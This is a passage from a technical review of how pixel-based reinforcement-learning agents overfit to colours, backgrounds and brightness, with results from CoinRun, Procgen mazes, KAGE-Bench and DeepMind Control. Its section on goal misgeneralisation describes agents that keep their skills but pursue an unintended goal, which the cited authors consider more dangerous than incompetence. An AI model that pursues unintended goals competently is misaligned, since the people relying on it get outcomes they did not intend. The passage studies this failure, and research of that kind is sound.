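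The researchers then showed the networks only the level-specific half, so that an agent could do well only by memorising each level. When the underlying task was linear-quadratic, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE could not memorise even 2. The networks that generalised best were therefore the worst at memorising levels from these images, despite having more weights. Their residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, may explain this as much as their size does.

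Larger networks did not always generalise better on CoinRun either. With 100 training levels, nearly all the image-classification networks tested reached the maximum training score of 10. On new levels, Inception-ResNet-v2 scored about 6.5 and AlexNet about 3. But ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5 and 5.5, and VGG-16 scored 3, the same as the smaller VGG-A.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the trained weights could predict the gap. For image classifiers, theorists have derived upper limits on the gap from the layers' norms, which measure the size of their weights. In the linear-quadratic problem, the norm of the combined matrix K fell along with the gap as the researchers added layers. But the theoretical limits use the product of the separate layers' norms, often multiplied by a term that grows with the number of weights, and these limits rose. When the researchers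 widened the layers instead, only one of the products they tried, based on the nuclear norm, tracked the gap. On CoinRun, they measured the difference between the scores of the chosen action and the next-best one, and divided it by similar norms. This measure also failed to predict the gap, because the norms grew so fast with network size that they outweighed everything else in it.

Penalising large first-layer weights considerably reduced the gap in the linear-quadratic problem. The level-specific numbers in that problem are always in the same inputs, so a penalty can suppress their influence. In a game, the same filters process both objects and background, which may be why the weight penalty that Lee and colleagues tried on CoinRun made no difference.

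### What observational overfitting covers

Song and colleagues introduced the term "observational overfitting" for dependence on image properties that are irrelevant to the task. They distinguished their work from earlier tests with changed backgrounds by requiring the background to correlate with progress. An agent that trains on a constant black background and fails on a purple one fits the general definition but does not meet this requirement. It helps to use "observational overfitting" for the failure in general and "spurious correlation" for only one of its causes, because the remedies differ. If the training background is constant, the agent needs to train on more varied backgrounds. If it correlates with progress, the agent needs examples in which that correlation fails.

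Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, dispute a different part of the definition. Song and colleagues treat each observation function as a separate decision process and measure the gap across processes. Bertoin and Rachelson consider this distinction unnecessary and treat all levels as parts of one process, so an unseen appearance is an unseen state. They still name misleading signals that correlate with progress as a cause of overfitting.

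In the scalar example, this would make θ part of the state. The average cost over new values of θ would stay the same, so only the description would change. The change matters more in practice, because Bertoin and Rachelson test on Procgen, where the gap can include failures to handle new layouts, which the scheme with f and g_θ excludes.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious correlation" in another sense, for two parts of the state that don't affect each other but have an unobserved common cause. For example, a self-driving car may encounter heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because of human activity that it can't observe. A policy that has learned this pattern may fail when a special event fills the roads at night. Traffic matters for driving, so only brightness could be a nuisance feature here.

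### Saliency and occlusion as evidence

A common type of saliency map blurs one small region of the frame at a time and records how much the network's output changes. It shows which pixels the output is sensitive to in that frame, but not what the agent uses them for or whether its return depends on them. The game could also never draw the blurred image, so the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play.

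Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. Only three were accompanied by more direct experimental evidence. One of the 46 claims was that an agent in a racing game recognises the time of day from the background colour and prepares for a new race.

They then tested such claims by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, saliency was high around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent aims for such gaps. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the saliency did not move with the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. Each change altered the reward over time,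 usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. Changes in saliency were weakly correlated with changes in reward, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent's play therefore depended on a number that has no effect on the game, but the saliency maps could not show how much.

The Sonic evidence is stronger than a saliency map alone. An agent trained on only the scoreboard can reach the training score, though one that sees the whole frame need not rely on the scoreboard. Covering the scoreboard during training makes agents somewhat better on new levels. Song and colleagues did not report a test like the Amidar one, which would change only the timer shown to a trained agent and so directly measure how much the agent depends on it.

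Comparing an agent's failures with its successes can also mislead. Demo-SCORE trains classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, in the bookshelf experiment, this method appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book and not the white background. The background was white in every test, so it could not separate failures from successes. Finding its effect requires either testing another colour or tracing failures back to the training data, as *CUPID* did.

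### Shuffled experience

Q-learning and SAC usually store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, found that this random sampling can destroy the evidence that a feature is spurious. Their learner predicts which of two classes a digit belongs to. The digit's shape gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, because the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Its colour gives the right answer 80 percent of the time in some periods and 90 percent in others, and the rate changes about every 10,000 steps. In the final test, colour is right only 10 percent of the time.

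An ordinary learner relied on colour and scored 85 percent in training and 10 percent in testing. Javed and colleagues tracked how much each weight varied over time and suppressed the features whose weights varied more than average. Their learner scored 75 percent in both training and testing.

The method works because the best weight for colour keeps changing. In a logistic model, the best weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for a feature that is right 80 percent of the time and 2.20 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. The weight for the digit stays at 1.10. But colour is right about 85 percent of the time in every batch sampled randomly from a buffer of 500,000 steps, so its weight settles near 1.73 instead of changing, and colour no longer stands out. When the researchers computed their measure on shuffled data, it failed to identify colour as spurious.

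This was a prediction task, so it doesn't show that agents with replay buffers overfit more to backgrounds. Suau argues that a buffer can reduce overfitting, because it contains experience from many earlier policies, which covers more varied paths and weakens correlations that come from a single routine. Replay can have both effects, since it adds variety but discards order. Order matters most when the data contain no outright counterexamples. In the scalar example, the levels θ = 1 and θ = −1 force the right solution even in random order, because the second input reverses its meaning between them. In the digit task, colour helped throughout training and only the strength of the link changed. When Javed and colleagues fixed that strength at 85 percent, a version of their method that learns from images also relied on colour, scoring 84 percent in training and 14 percent in the test.

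## Telling objects apart by colour

An agent can also overfit to the colour of the object it has to find. If every goal in training is yellow, the agent can learn to find goals by looking for yellow. It may then miss a goal of another colour, or go to a yellow object that is not the goal.

### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO in a version of Procgen's maze game. Each level had a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, which the agent was rewarded for reaching. In the test, they replaced it with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, both randomly placed, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

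Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that this was a weak test of shape. The game shrinks each frame from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this reduces a line or a gem to one to four coloured pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent can't go to a red line missing from its image, whatever it has learned about lines. The yellow line and the yellow gem also differed slightly in shade, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

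### One colour channel at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these problems. It always has 5 by 5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. The lines and gems have pure colours, with each channel at 0 or 255. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

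For most versions of the task, the researchers trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects. An agent's preference for an object is the share of episodes in which it reaches that object first. On its way to one object, an agent steps on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so a preference of 80 percent counts as a full preference. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96.

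On textured backgrounds, most agents trained on a yellow line went to the yellow gem rather than the red line, while several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went to it instead of the gem. When it was blue, some agents stopped acting competently. A simple preference for yellow or for lines would have led to the same choice whatever the line's colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this pattern to the red, green and blue channels that make up each pixel. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either.

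| Object on black | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line on black, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red channel goes to the gem when the alternative is a green line, for the same reason. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the choice of channel is arbitrary.

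This explains why agents miss a line, but not why some prefer a line to a gem. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that looked only for green pixels should choose each about half the time. To prefer the line, it must also respond to shape or avoid objects that are bright in the red channel, as the yellow gem is.

A linear score shows how colour and shape could combine. Suppose the agent goes to the object with the highest value of

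w_R·R + w_G·G + u·L,

where R and G are 1 if the object appears in the red or green channel, and L is 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. If the yellow line must score 1, training fixes only the sum w_R + w_G + u, and the separate weights are underdetermined, as they were for a constant background.

| w_R | w_G | u | Yellow line | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
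| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

All four agents would do equally well in training. In the test, the first goes to the gem whichever line it meets. The second prefers the green line to the gem and the gem to the red line, and the third does the reverse. The fourth prefers the green line to the red line and both lines to the gem, as one real agent did (random seed 8894). Colour alone could not produce this order in the linear model, because with u = 0 a red line beats a yellow gem only if w_G is negative, which would put the green line last.

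The backgrounds probably explain why red and green lines gave such different results at first. The game's textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The difference also disappeared on grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels, but the agents lost much more of their competence.

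The agents trained on black also chose between a red line and a green one. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel account is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56 percent of the variance in the second. In the linear model, the first preference depends on w_G − w_R and the second on w_G − u, so the correlation should be clear but imperfect if agents also differ in how much they rely on shape.

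The researchers trained 512 agents to look for rare behaviour, using a white line on a black background, which appears in all three colour channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if the blue channel made no difference to them. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence of what a training method usually produces.

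Another result fits the channel account less well. A red line on black appears only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to keep pursuing lines. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, which they could not explain. The yellow line looks the same as the training line in the red channel, so the green channel may have made the difference. No goal in training contained green, so the starting weights could have led some agents to pursue green and others to avoid it. Some of these agents also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, stepping on them less often than they would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken these lines for walls.

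### When shape matters more

Newer evidence shows that agents do not always rely on colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to find one of 12 objects in a maze. Each object was a red, blue or black cross, plus, ring or diamond. The researchers then tested each agent for 100 episodes on every one of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

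Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that gives each feature a strength based on how much training on it affects later choices. The cross had a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. The maze walls were also black, so black did little to distinguish a goal, and agents trained on black goals chose by shape.

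The size of the objects could explain much of the disagreement with the 2021 experiment. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, where its shape is much easier to recognise than in one to four pixels. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze were almost as large, about 13 pixels across, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A diagonal line may be a weak shape, like the diamond, or yellow may be a strong colour because it appears in two channels. The two studies also used different networks, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their comparison between the red cross and the red diamond could partly reflect the random seed.

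Earlier training matters too. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger. The agent could already reach the new goal by following red, so it had little to gain from learning the new shape.

### Whether colour is a nuisance

Whether a goal's colour is a nuisance feature depends on the reward the designer intends. A reward for reaching lines and a reward for reaching yellow objects are identical in every level that contains only a yellow line. Suppose the test then offers a red line and a yellow gem. If the designer wants the agent to reach lines, only the line's appearance has changed, and an agent that goes to the gem has failed. The gem is the right choice if the designer wants it to reach yellow objects. Until the designer decides, the test has no correct choice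 and there is no generalisation gap to measure.

To learn which of the two rewards is correct, the agent needs training levels in which they differ. Langosco and colleagues tried this with position instead of colour. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level usually ran past a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied a similar maze, in which cheese usually lies in a corner. It found that methods for automatically choosing training levels increased the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere, and in some cases mitigated the failure. For colour, the equivalent would be to include some levels with a rewarded red line and an unrewarded yellow gem. An agent that must obey traffic lights would instead need to learn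 to rely on colour, because there the colour gives the instruction.

### The wrong object or a loss of competence

An agent that walks straight to a yellow gem fails differently from one that gets stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues call the first failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal. They argue that this failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

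To tell the two apart, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through states and actions:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d).

Here, p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with weights η(R). Similarly, p_dev is the probability of the path if the agent is following some fixed rule d from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules in the same way. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

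The researchers checked this definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the number of steps instead.

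Neither return nor preference alone can distinguish the two failures. Suppose that only the line earns a reward, of 10 points. An agent with a full preference for the gem reaches the line first in about 20 percent of episodes, so it averages about 2 points. An agent that moves randomly reaches each object first about equally often, so it averages nearly 5 points despite having no skill. Its preference is about 50 percent, the same as that of a competent agent that goes for both objects equally often. These two agents differ in the number of steps they take, 96 for the random agent and 4 for the competent one.

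### Brightness and contrast

In slides about the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a loss of competence with an agent that sees images with altered contrast. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in detail in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*. Their simulated users are computer models of a human arm, with joints and muscles, that learn to point at a target or follow a moving one. Designers can use them to test an interface before trying it on people. The researchers used PPO to train simulated users on greyscale images, where 0 is black and 1 is white, in 247 configurations that varied the brightness of the background, of the target and arm, and of any distractor. They then tested the simulated users at brightness levels not seen in training.

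Without a distractor, the agents learned to point under every combination, with success rates between 70 and 100 percent. Agents trained with black objects on a black background did best in training but worst when conditions changed, and even a small change in brightness made their pointing collapse. Agents did better when the test kept the order of brightness from training, for example with objects darker than the background. A filter whose weights add up to zero could produce this effect. Its output at the edge of an object depends on the difference in brightness between object and background, so brightening both equally leaves the output unchanged, while reversing their order flips its sign.

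When the scene included a distractor, the background brightness was always 0.25. A static distractor had the same shape as the target, so agents in the pointing task could tell them apart only by brightness, and success fell as the two became closer in brightness. Brightness mattered much less if the distractor moved, because the agents received several frames and could use the motion. Agents trained with objects close to the background in brightness were more robust in these conditions, but mostly when the test brightness stayed near the training values. Larger changes, such as from 0.28 to 0.5, could still sharply reduce success.

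Low contrast itself may not be what makes these agents robust. The background brightness was always 0.25, so objects close to it in brightness were also always dark grey, and that shade might help for other reasons. In the tests where the background varied, the black-on-black agents had no contrast and were the least robust.

The size of these effects is also uncertain. Each pointing result comes from only 20 trials, so a success rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers repeated their first pointing experiments with three seeds and found little variation, but they trained only one agent for each of the other configurations. Small differences between configurations could therefore be noise, though a collapse in the success rate after a slight change is less likely to be. The success rates don't show whether an agent that failed had pointed at the distractor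 or at nothing in particular.

Selder and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a black background may learn the shortcut already considered for KAGE-Bench, treating every pixel above zero as part of an object. This fits agents that learned with lighter objects on black. It does not clearly fit agents that learned with black objects on black, where target and background are both nominally zero, unless shading makes some of the target's pixels brighter. It also does not fit the distractor tests, where agents trained with black objects on a grey background were also fragile, because those agents would need the opposite rule, treating pixels at zero as part of an object.

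Weights left at their starting values do not explain the distractor results either, because a grey background gives the first-layer weights nonzero inputs to learn from. One could test whether zero-valued pixels contribute to the failures by adding a constant to every pixel in both training and testing, so that black is no longer zero but all differences in brightness stay the same. If the agents trained on black became more robust, the zeros were part of the problem.

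## How performance falls on unseen colours

How much performance a pixel policy loses depends on the task, on what changes colour and on how the drop is measured. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on nine tasks from DeepMind Control, where agents move simulated bodies by driving their joints. They trained the agents with SAC, then tested them without further training in 100 fixed colour schemes that changed the foreground, the background and the body itself.

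### Nine tasks in random colours

The agents saw three successive frames at a time, cropped at random during training. Cropping can help an agent tolerate changes of position, but nothing in training varied the colours. The researchers also trained a blind agent, which received only its own previous actions. Its return shows how much of each task an agent can do without seeing anything. The last column of the table uses it to calculate how much of the benefit of sight survived the new colours:

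(R_new − R_blind) / (R_train − R_blind) × 100%.

| Task | Return, training colours | Return, random colours | Relative fall (%) | Return, blind agent | Benefit of sight kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 387 | 154 | 60 | 264 | −89 |
| Walker, walk | 847 | 414 | 51 | 235 | 29 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 725 | 411 | 43 | 150 | 45 |
| Finger, turn | 462 | 270 | 42 | 172 | 34 |
| Reacher | 264 | 163 | 38 | 107 | 36 |
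| Cartpole, swing up | 850 | 592 | 30 | 132 | 64 |
| Walker, stand | 959 | 719 | 25 | 388 | 58 |
| Finger, spin | 809 | 626 | 23 | 3 | 77 |
| Cartpole, balance | 978 | 857 | 12 | 646 | 64 |

Scores fell most on the running cheetah and walking figure tasks. In new colours, the cheetah agent scored lower than the blind agent, which receives no images. On pole balancing, the score fell by only 12 percent, but a blind agent already earns 646 points there, so the agent lost over a third of the points that sight had added.

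Each return is a mean over ten seeds. The walking result is clear, since the standard deviation between seeds was 71 points in the training colours and 74 in the new ones. For the ball in the cup, it was 355 points in the training colours, so the 43 percent fall is much less certain.

Policies lost twice as large a share of their return on walking as on standing, although both tasks use the same body. They also lost more on swinging the pole up than on balancing it. Both differences fit the earlier point that the loss depends on the consequences of a wrong action. A wrong movement can trip a walking figure but may only make a standing one sway.

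The same agents were also tested with video backgrounds. Return fell by only 27 percent in the walking task, about half as much as with random colours, but by 56 percent in the pole swing-up task, nearly twice as much as with random colours. The videos replaced only the background, so a good part of the walker's loss with random colours may have come from the change in its body's colour. Coloured shapes placed around the scene barely affected return in the pole task but cut it by 76 percent in the ball-catching task.

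Hansen and colleagues also trained SAC agents in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. Under changing disco lights, the agents' success rate fell from 100 to 72 percent at reaching a marked spot and from 88 to 60 percent at pushing a cube. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so its margin of error is several points.

### Kinds of change in KAGE-Bench

Unlike random colour schemes, which change everything at once, KAGE-Bench changes one thing at a time, so Cherepanov and colleagues could compare six kinds of change in the same platform game.

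| What changes | Pairs | Success in training (%) | Success in test (%) | Relative fall in success (%) | Relative fall in distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric and other image filters | 9 | 83 | 11 | 86.8 | 12 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82 | 16 | 80.5 | 21 |
| Colour of the platforms (layout) | 1 | 86 | 32 | 62.8 | 4 |
| Background | 10 | 90 | 42 | 53.3 | 30 |
| Added distractors | 6 | 81 | 56 | 30.9 | 4 |
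| Appearance of the player | 5 | 76 | 60 | 21.1 | 2 |

The order depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. The average for backgrounds combines two groups of five pairs. In the first group, agents trained only on black backgrounds, and the mean fall was about 96 percent. In the second, the training backgrounds were coloured or photographic, and the mean fall was about 7 percent. Changing the background after training on plain black is therefore at least as harmful as applying the filters. The layout figure comes from a single pair, in which cyan platforms turned red.

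Filters that change only colour can be as damaging as any other filter. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees cut the success rate from 86 to 1 percent, and removing all colour cut it from 100 to 2 percent. The grey image still shows every shape, so shape and brightness alone were not enough for these agents to succeed reliably.

Changing the player from a teal circle to a pink one reduced success only from 99 to 85 percent, but adding one indigo circle reduced it from 99 to 57 percent. Seven shapes identical to the player reduced it from 75 to 6 percent, whereas animated characters scattered through the level had almost no effect. Evidently, what a new patch of colour resembles can matter more than how much of the screen it fills.

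Training success varies from 60 to 100 percent among the nine filter pairs, although the training condition has the same name in all of them. The standard errors are consistent with most seeds learning the game almost perfectly and up to four in ten never learning it. A seed that always fails adds nothing to the training or test success rate, so it has little effect on the relative fall. The relative fall is therefore a better basis for comparing these pairs than the test score alone.

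### Agents that keep moving but do not finish

With the colour removed, agents still covered 436 units on average, compared with 499 in training, but only 2 percent of episodes counted as successes. The success threshold of 490 units explains much of this low rate. An ideal run covers about 500 units in 500 steps, so an agent can lose only about ten steps and still succeed. An agent that runs 10 percent too slowly covers 450 units and fails every time.

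Success can thus fall by 98 percent because agents arrive late. Agents trained on black and tested on other backgrounds fail in a more basic way, as they cover 50 to 73 percent less distance. Many of them must spend much of the episode stuck or moving very slowly.

Red platforms again reduced success far more than distance, by 63 percent compared with 4 percent. An agent can apparently get through most of the level without recognising the platforms well. The blind rule described earlier, which always runs right and jumps, supports this with its success rate of 59 percent.

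The same blind rule also provides a baseline for absolute success, at 59 percent of episodes. Agents trained on black fall far below it, succeeding in only 1 to 7 percent of episodes on a new background. Those trained on red, green and blue are just above it, at 65 percent on new colours, and those trained on photographs reach 78 to 98 percent. Across the whole benchmark, test success is below 59 percent in 25 of the 34 pairs. However, the blind rule's constant jumping gives it a return of about −5,000, while the agents trained on black score between −1,454 and −1,979 on new backgrounds because they still jump less, even though they rarely reach the end.

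### Why the best checkpoint understates the gap

KAGE-Bench takes the best of about five tests separately for each appearance, which tends to make the gap look smaller. Success in the training appearance usually rises and then stays near its maximum, so the best test is little better than the last. But success in the new appearance can rise and fall during training, so the best test may be much better than the last.

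Chance alone has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a new colour is 10 percent at all five tests. With 128 episodes per test, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the best of the five results will be about 13 percent on average. If the agent's true success rate on the training colour is 99 percent, its best result there can be at most 1 point higher. The measured relative fall is then about 87 percent instead of 90. The fall could instead be overstated in a run whose training score fluctuates more than its test score, but that seems unlikely when training success is close to 100 percent.

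The finding that agents keep moving without finishing holds despite the method. In each run, the success rate in the test where the agent travelled farthest can't be higher than the best success rate in that run, so the agents that covered 436 units in grey succeeded in at most 2 percent of those episodes on average.

### Robot hands under colour and camera changes

The drop in performance can also be checked outside platform games, on the simulated robot hand in RL-ViGen. Wibowo and colleagues recalculated the drop there for four methods besides PIE-G and SGQN. They read the training values off published curves, so their percentages are approximate. The colour tests changed the background, the objects and the texture of the table, and the video tests added moving backgrounds and lights.

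| Method | Training success (%) | Colour, easy / hard | Video, easy / hard | Camera, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.2 | 61 / 22 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 / 32 | 66 / 32 | 73 / 51 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 / 60 | 66 / 56 | 71 / 16 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / – | 61 / 23 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 / 37 | 50 / 34 | 61 / 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 / 23 | 34 / 20 | 42 / 9.9 |

VRL3 and CURL, which mainly aim to learn quickly from images, lost nearly all of their success under even the easy colour changes but kept about 70 percent of it under the easy camera changes. SRM, SVEA and PIE-G, which like SGQN were designed to cope with visual change, did worst under the hard camera changes. A policy can therefore be very sensitive to colour without being equally sensitive to camera position.

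Moving backgrounds did not hurt performance much more than still ones. PIE-G, for example, scored 60 percent under the hard colour changes and 56 percent under the hard video changes. A policy can fail even when the background is still. In another set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a new static background alone cut the return of DrQ-v2 by 90 percent and that of PIE-G by 30 percent.

### Repainted houses

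*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) tested whether larger colour changes cause larger falls in performance, using agents that had to find a bed, fridge or television in simulated houses. The researchers trained eight types of agent in five houses, with five seeds for each combination, making 200 agents. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps in one house. The researchers then changed one aspect of that house's appearance and tested the agent from the same 25 starting positions. An agent succeeded if the goal was visible and within 1.5 metres before 200 steps had passed.

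Of the eight types, one was ordinary PPO and another was PPO with random colour changes during training. Three more used PPO with an encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2) that other researchers had trained on large image collections and that stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. The remaining three, DreamerV3 and two versions of TD-MPC2, learned a model that predicts what will happen next. One version of TD-MPC2 also used DINOv2.

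| Change | Mean success, eight types (%) | PPO (%) | TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 94 | 99 |
| Small added objects | 94 | 93 | 99 |
| Lighting | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| Sky | 89 | 75 | 98 |
| Appearance of other objects | 90 | 86 | 97 |
| Appearance of the goal | 86 | 58 | 98 |
| Materials of walls, floors and ceilings | 66 | 59 | 89 |

New surface materials reduced performance the most on average. For PPO, a new model of the goal object reduced performance just as much, although it changed few pixels. These tests do not isolate colour, since new materials also have new textures and a replacement bed can have a different shape.

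To measure the colour shift, Srivastava and colleagues compared histograms of the red, green and blue values before and after each change. Their measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average amount by which one has to move the values to turn one histogram into the other. For two images with n pixels each, one can compute it for a colour channel by sorting the values in both and averaging the differences:

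W₁ = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|.

Sorting discards each pixel's position. If a two-pixel image changes from (0, 200) to (200, 0), W₁ is zero, even though each pixel has changed by 200. If both values instead rise by 20, W₁ equals the average change per pixel, 20.

Across all the changed houses, the rank correlation between W₁ and the fall in success was 0.73, where 1 would mean that a larger shift always came with a larger fall. But most of this correlation came from the difference between houses with new surfaces, whose colours shifted by 8 to 71 levels out of 255, and houses without them, whose colours shifted by at most 15. The correlation was only 0.37 among houses without new surfaces and 0.11 among those with them. The average change per pixel correlated more strongly with the fall in success overall, at 0.86, probably because it keeps some information about where the image changed.

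The size of the colour shift can be a misleading guide to how far performance falls. In one house, replacing the bed hardly changed the histograms but lowered PPO's success rate by 41 points. New surfaces shifted the colour channels by 58 to 81 levels but lowered it by only 14 points.

The kind of colour change matters too. New lighting and a new sky shifted the histograms by similar amounts, averaging 5.6 and 5.4 levels. PPO's success stayed almost the same under the new lighting but fell to 75 percent under the new sky. The lighting mostly made the whole image brighter or darker, whereas the sky changed the balance between the colours. In one house, the new sky shifted red by 17.5 levels and blue by only 2.9.

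Results also varied between houses. New surfaces reduced average success from 96 to 87 percent in one house and from 90 to 32 percent in another. Each house had only one set of new surfaces, so the experiment can't show whether the house or the choice of materials caused the difference. Srivastava and colleagues point out that agents may use surfaces to work out where they are. If so, new materials would remove a landmark the agent relied on in training, as well as change the colours.

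For PPO, the separate changes lowered success by a total of 94 points, but all of them together lowered it by only 64. If each change removed a fixed share of the remaining successes, about 27 percent success would be left, close to the 29 percent observed. For TD-MPC2 with its own encoder, each change had a mild effect alone, but all of them together lowered success to 53 percent, below the roughly 68 percent that the same rule predicts.

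### How errors compound

An agent that makes a wrong move ends up in a state it rarely saw in training, which mostly covered the states along its successful routine. It has had less practice in getting back on course, and the colours are unfamiliar too, so further errors become more likely.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose an agent on course makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each step, and an agent off course recovers with probability ρ. In the long run it is off course for a share

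ε / (ε + ρ)

of the time.

| Condition | ε | ρ | Time off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training colours | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% |
| New colours, recovery unaffected | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| New colours, recovery impaired | 0.05 | 0.02 | 71% |

In this example, mistakes become five times as frequent, but time off course rises fifteenfold because recovery is also harder. If recovery is impossible, the chance of getting through T steps is (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, an agent would get through 200 steps only 13 percent of the time.

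The number of steps an agent spends off course can also grow faster than the length of the task. An agent that makes one mistake per thousand steps and never recovers spends about 19 of its first 200 steps off course on average. If it recovered after one step each time, the average would be 0.2 steps. While mistakes are rare, the time off course grows roughly as εT²/2, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task makes it about four times as large.

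In KAGE-Bench, an agent that recovers from missed jumps can still fail the episode, because it has only about ten steps to spare. If each miss delayed the agent by five steps, a third miss would make it fail.

Hansen and colleagues provide a limited check on how far errors compound by running some agents in new colours for episodes ten times as long as usual. These agents had learned an extra prediction task alongside SAC, but their weights stayed fixed during the test. On the seven tasks tested, the average return per 1,000 steps was between 11 percent lower and 12 percent higher than in episodes of normal length, so performance did not keep getting worse. This result is still consistent with compounding, because in the model above, time off course settles at a constant level within a few dozen steps.

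A more direct test would record the latent states that an agent visits in its training colours, render the same states in new colours and count how many actions change, which would give the rate of mistakes in familiar states. Comparing this rate with the rate in a full run in the new colours would show how much the mistakes compound. Returns and success rates from whole episodes combine the two effects.

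### Errors of recognition and errors of decision

A wrong action can originate in two parts of the network. In a recognition error, the encoder's features no longer distinguish between situations that matter, such as a gap and solid ground. In a decision error, the features still distinguish between them, but the action layer maps them to the wrong action.

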